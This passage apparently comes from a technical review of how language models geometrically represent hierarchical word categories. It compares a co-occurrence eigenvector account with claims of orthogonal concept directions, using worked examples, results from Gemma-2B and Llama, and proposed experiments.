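M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

The co-occurrence measure is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance and about 0.67 if they appear together twice that often. It cannot exceed 2.

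Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one vector per word from such neighbours. Earlier research showed that the leading eigenvectors of M can be used to approximate these vectors. Each eigenvector gives one coordinate of a word's vector, equal to the word's entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. If M has no negative eigenvalues and we keep all the eigenvectors, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is exactly M_ij.

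The assumption connecting co-occurrence to WordNet is that M_ij depends only on d, the number of WordNet links between the two words. The measured averages fit 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), so the average association falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each extra link. The error bars are standard errors of these averages, so they don't show how far individual pairs depart from the formula.

### A tree of four words

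Suppose that flower and tree are plants, bird and fish are animals, and the associations are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| tree | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| fish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The eigenvectors are easy to find because swapping flower with tree, or plants with animals, leaves the table unchanged:

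| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6 | nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2 | plants from animals |
| (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | flower from tree |
| (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | bird from fish |

The coarse split has a larger eigenvalue than a fine split because it keeps siblings on the same side. The siblings' association of 0.4 therefore raises its eigenvalue, but lowers that of a fine split, which separates them. If the association is a between siblings and b between the other pairs, the coarse split's eigenvalue is 1 + a − 2b and the fine split's is 1 − a, so the coarse split's is larger whenever a > b.

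Multiplying by the square roots of the eigenvalues gives the word vectors:

- flower = (0.63, 0.55, 0.55, 0)
- tree = (0.63, 0.55, −0.55, 0)
- bird = (0.63, −0.55, 0, 0.55)
- fish = (0.63, −0.55, 0, −0.55)

The average plant is (0.63, 0.55, 0, 0), and the step from it to flower, (0, 0, 0.55, 0), is perpendicular to it. The plant-animal contrast lies along the second axis and the bird-fish contrast along the fourth, so these are also perpendicular. These are the right angles of Theorem 8, but here they come from the symmetry of the table, not from any requirement about steering.

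Nava and Wyart prove the general version for trees in which every node has two branches. The eigenvectors can be chosen so that each is either constant across a level or contrasts the two branches below a single node. If association falls with distance, the leading contrast for a taller subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a shorter one. They extend the result to other regular trees, but WordNet is irregular and fits only approximately.

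Their fitted formula would give the four words eigenvalues of 2.16, 2.11, 1.80 and 1.80. These are close enough that a little noise can mix the splits, so Nava and Wyart compare groups of eigenvectors instead of single ones.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma-2B

They kept 11,735 nouns, each a single token in Gemma's vocabulary and each standing for one WordNet meaning. They therefore did not count "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" as three words, whereas Park and colleagues did. From these nouns they sampled trees of 15 words, each with a root, two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. Only 21 roots had enough descendants, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees from each.

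For each tree, they compared the first k eigenvectors of the words' actual dot products with the first k that the distance formula predicts. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages k/15 for random sets. One control reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary, and a stricter one only rearranged the 15 vectors within each tree.

The overlap was above both controls for word2vec and for Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors, and it remained so when Nava and Wyart used a different formula for the decay with distance. Trees of seven words could be built for 144 roots, and for most of these the overlap was above the stricter control.

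The word2vec result is weaker than the Gemma result because Nava and Wyart built the word2vec vectors directly from M, without running word2vec's training, and had also fitted the distance formula to M. The test therefore shows mainly that an average over WordNet also describes particular trees. Gemma's vectors came from training a language model on three trillion tokens, so the way they were made did not guarantee that they would agree with counts from Wikipedia.

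Even so, this agreement doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct, because the nested structure that Park and colleagues describe can produce the same table, and therefore the same eigenvectors. For example, each of the four words could have three mutually perpendicular parts: an organism part with squared length 0.1, a plant or animal part with 0.3, and a part of its own with 0.6. Siblings share the first two parts, so their dot product is 0.4. The other pairs share only the first, so their dot product is 0.1.

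### Where the two accounts disagree

Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust, but argue that it can be explained without exactly orthogonal concept directions or a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

Their main evidence is a set of artificial word vectors generated from the distance formula alone. They estimated category vectors from these using Park and colleagues' method, including the separate 70 per cent samples. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero for true parents and far from zero for random ones, as in Gemma-2B, though with more spread.

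So similarities that fall with WordNet distance are enough to pass the test. This doesn't show that the hierarchy is unreal, since WordNet distances were used to build the artificial vectors. It also doesn't prove that co-occurrence produced the geometry in Gemma. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function but "is not driven by it", which goes further than their evidence. A language model must learn which words fit which contexts to predict text, so co-occurrence and function are hard to separate in its training.

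Park and colleagues say that they do not try to explain why linear representations exist, only what structure they have if they do. The two papers therefore address partly different questions, but they conflict over departures from a right angle. In Park and colleagues' theory the angles are exact, so any departure is due to noise or imperfect learning, whereas under the co-occurrence account some departures should remain even without noise.

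A category's own name can cause a departure from orthogonality when it is in the category's word list. Suppose the plant list is "plant", "flower" and "tree", with "plant" one link from each of the others. The fitted formula gives associations of 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 between "plant" and "flower", and 0.17 between "flower" and "tree". The list's average vector then has a squared length of 0.947, but its dot product with "flower" is 0.902, because "plant" is closer to the middle of the group. The cosine between the average and the step from it to "flower" is therefore about −0.04 instead of zero.

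One could test this by using text counts to predict the departure for each parent-child pair in WordNet, then comparing the predictions with the cosines in Gemma-2B. A strong correlation would favour the co-occurrence explanation. If the departures are only noise, they should not correlate with the counts, and they should change when the vectors are estimated from different words.

Projecting non-members onto a category's vector would be a less decisive test. In the four-word example, "tree" and "bird" have projections of 0.4 and 0.1 onto the flower vector, and the nested structure gives the same two numbers.

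The most direct test would be to train small models on two versions of an artificial text. In the first, a word's category would help to predict what follows, but related words would not appear near each other. In the second, related words would appear together, but their categories would not help with prediction. The hierarchical geometry should appear in the first version if it comes from the categories' usefulness for prediction, and in the second if it comes from co-occurrence.

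Park and colleagues found that hierarchical orthogonality failed in Gemma-2B without whitening, whereas Nava and Wyart report similar conclusions with and without it. These findings can both be true, because Nava and Wyart's unwhitened test measured the overlap of eigenvectors, not the cosine between parent and step. The artificial vectors passed the cosine test without whitening, so co-occurrence that depends on WordNet distance does not by itself explain why Gemma's vectors need it. A few dominant axes unrelated to the hierarchy could be the reason.

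A similar symmetry argument applies to separable concepts, although Nava and Wyart did not test any. Take "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", and average the two gender differences and the two language differences. The dot product of these averages is

¼ (|reine − king|² − |queen − roi|²).

The two directions are therefore perpendicular exactly when "king" is as far from "reine" as "queen" is from "roi". Text statistics that are the same for both pairs would be enough to make the directions perpendicular.

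### Intermediate layers and names of several tokens

All these tests use single tokens and the output layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* examines the layers in between, where Masaki Sakata and colleagues looked for relations such as Osaka being part of Japan. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the hidden vector at the last token of "Osaka" in an earlier layer (layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and the average hidden vector over the tokens of "Japan" in a later one (layer 21).
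2. Approximate the model's computation between them by a linear map, o = Ws + b. The matrix W records how much each coordinate of the output changes when each coordinate of the input changes slightly, averaged over eight examples.
3. Run the map backwards from "Japan", keeping only the strongest 160 dimensions, to get a "part of Japan" vector in the earlier layer.

They trained a separate map for each level of the hierarchy in each of five domains. To see whether the maps worked on new branches, they tested them on branches left out of training. For example, they trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on places in Asia and Africa. They kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice question.

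Accuracy is the share of test items for which the correct parent's vector has the largest dot product with the item's hidden vector. For causality, they subtracted the vector for the true parent, added that for another, and counted how often the model then found the new parent more probable. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the plain average of each parent's members for comparison:

| Domain | Accuracy, linear map | Accuracy, average | Causality, linear map | Causality, average |
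|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The causality scores depend heavily on the prompt. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the score was 0.12 with the multiple-choice format and 0.47 with plain sentences of the form "X is a". Across the four models, scores peaked when the maps kept roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. When Sakata and colleagues applied a map from one domain to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high but causality fell sharply.

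This is good evidence that parent–child relations have a linear form inside the network, including for names like "Babe Ruth", but it is not evidence about orthogonality. Sakata and colleagues did not measure the angle between a parent's vector and the step to its child, and they count an intervention as a success if "Germany" overtakes "France", whatever else changes. They found that different domains use subspaces with less overlap, but two random 160-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by only 160/4,096 ≈ 0.04 on average, so low overlap would not be evidence that the model separates the domains.

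Nava and Wyart also looked at the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The predicted splits were still detectable there, but the overlap was much weaker than at the output.

### Why output whitening does not carry over

Neither study whitened the hidden vectors with the output covariance, and the theory gives no direct reason to do so. Park and colleagues say the technique works only for the final layer and call the geometry of internal layers an open question.

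At the final layer, adding a vector s to λ(x) changes the log odds of word b against word a by s·(γ(b) − γ(a)). If we add a small s to a hidden vector in an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform it first. Let J be the matrix that describes this transformation for small changes. The log odds then change by approximately

(Js)·(γ(b) − γ(a)) = s·Jᵀ(γ(b) − γ(a)).

In the earlier layer's coordinates, the word difference is Jᵀ(γ(b) − γ(a)), so its covariance is JᵀΣJ, not Σ. Suppose Σ = diag(100, 1) and the remaining layers swap the two axes. The output directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) then correspond to (1, 10) and (−1, 10) in the earlier layer. Whitening these with JᵀΣJ = diag(1, 100) gives a cosine of 0, the same as whitening the output directions with Σ, but whitening them with Σ gives 0.9998.

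Correcting for J would not give a single inner product for the whole layer, because later layers are nonlinear, so J changes from one text to the next. The output covariance might still be a useful approximation where later layers change the activations little, but someone would have to show that for each layer.

The relation does seem to change with depth. Acharya and colleagues measured how far activation directions lean towards the low-variance axes of the output covariance. Their index averaged −0.009 at the embedding layer, −0.17 after the first transformer layer and about −0.30 near the middle of the network. At the output, the index was almost the same whether they computed the covariance from the input vectors (−0.271) or the output vectors (−0.274), so the pattern is not specific to the output covariance used in the theory.

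*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses Σ^(1/2) to measure the length of differences between activations. The length of a difference v is √(vᵀΣv), the standard deviation across the vocabulary of the changes in token scores from adding v to the context vector. This is a sensible measure of size at the final layer, but it loses this meaning for a difference taken from an earlier layer, because later layers change v before it reaches the output.

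The attention mechanism inside the network also uses the softmax formula, to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. Park and colleagues mention this in their 2026 paper and suggest studying how the geometry of attention and of the output affects the layers between them. However, attention scores positions in a text, so the covariance would come from that text's vectors and not from a fixed vocabulary.
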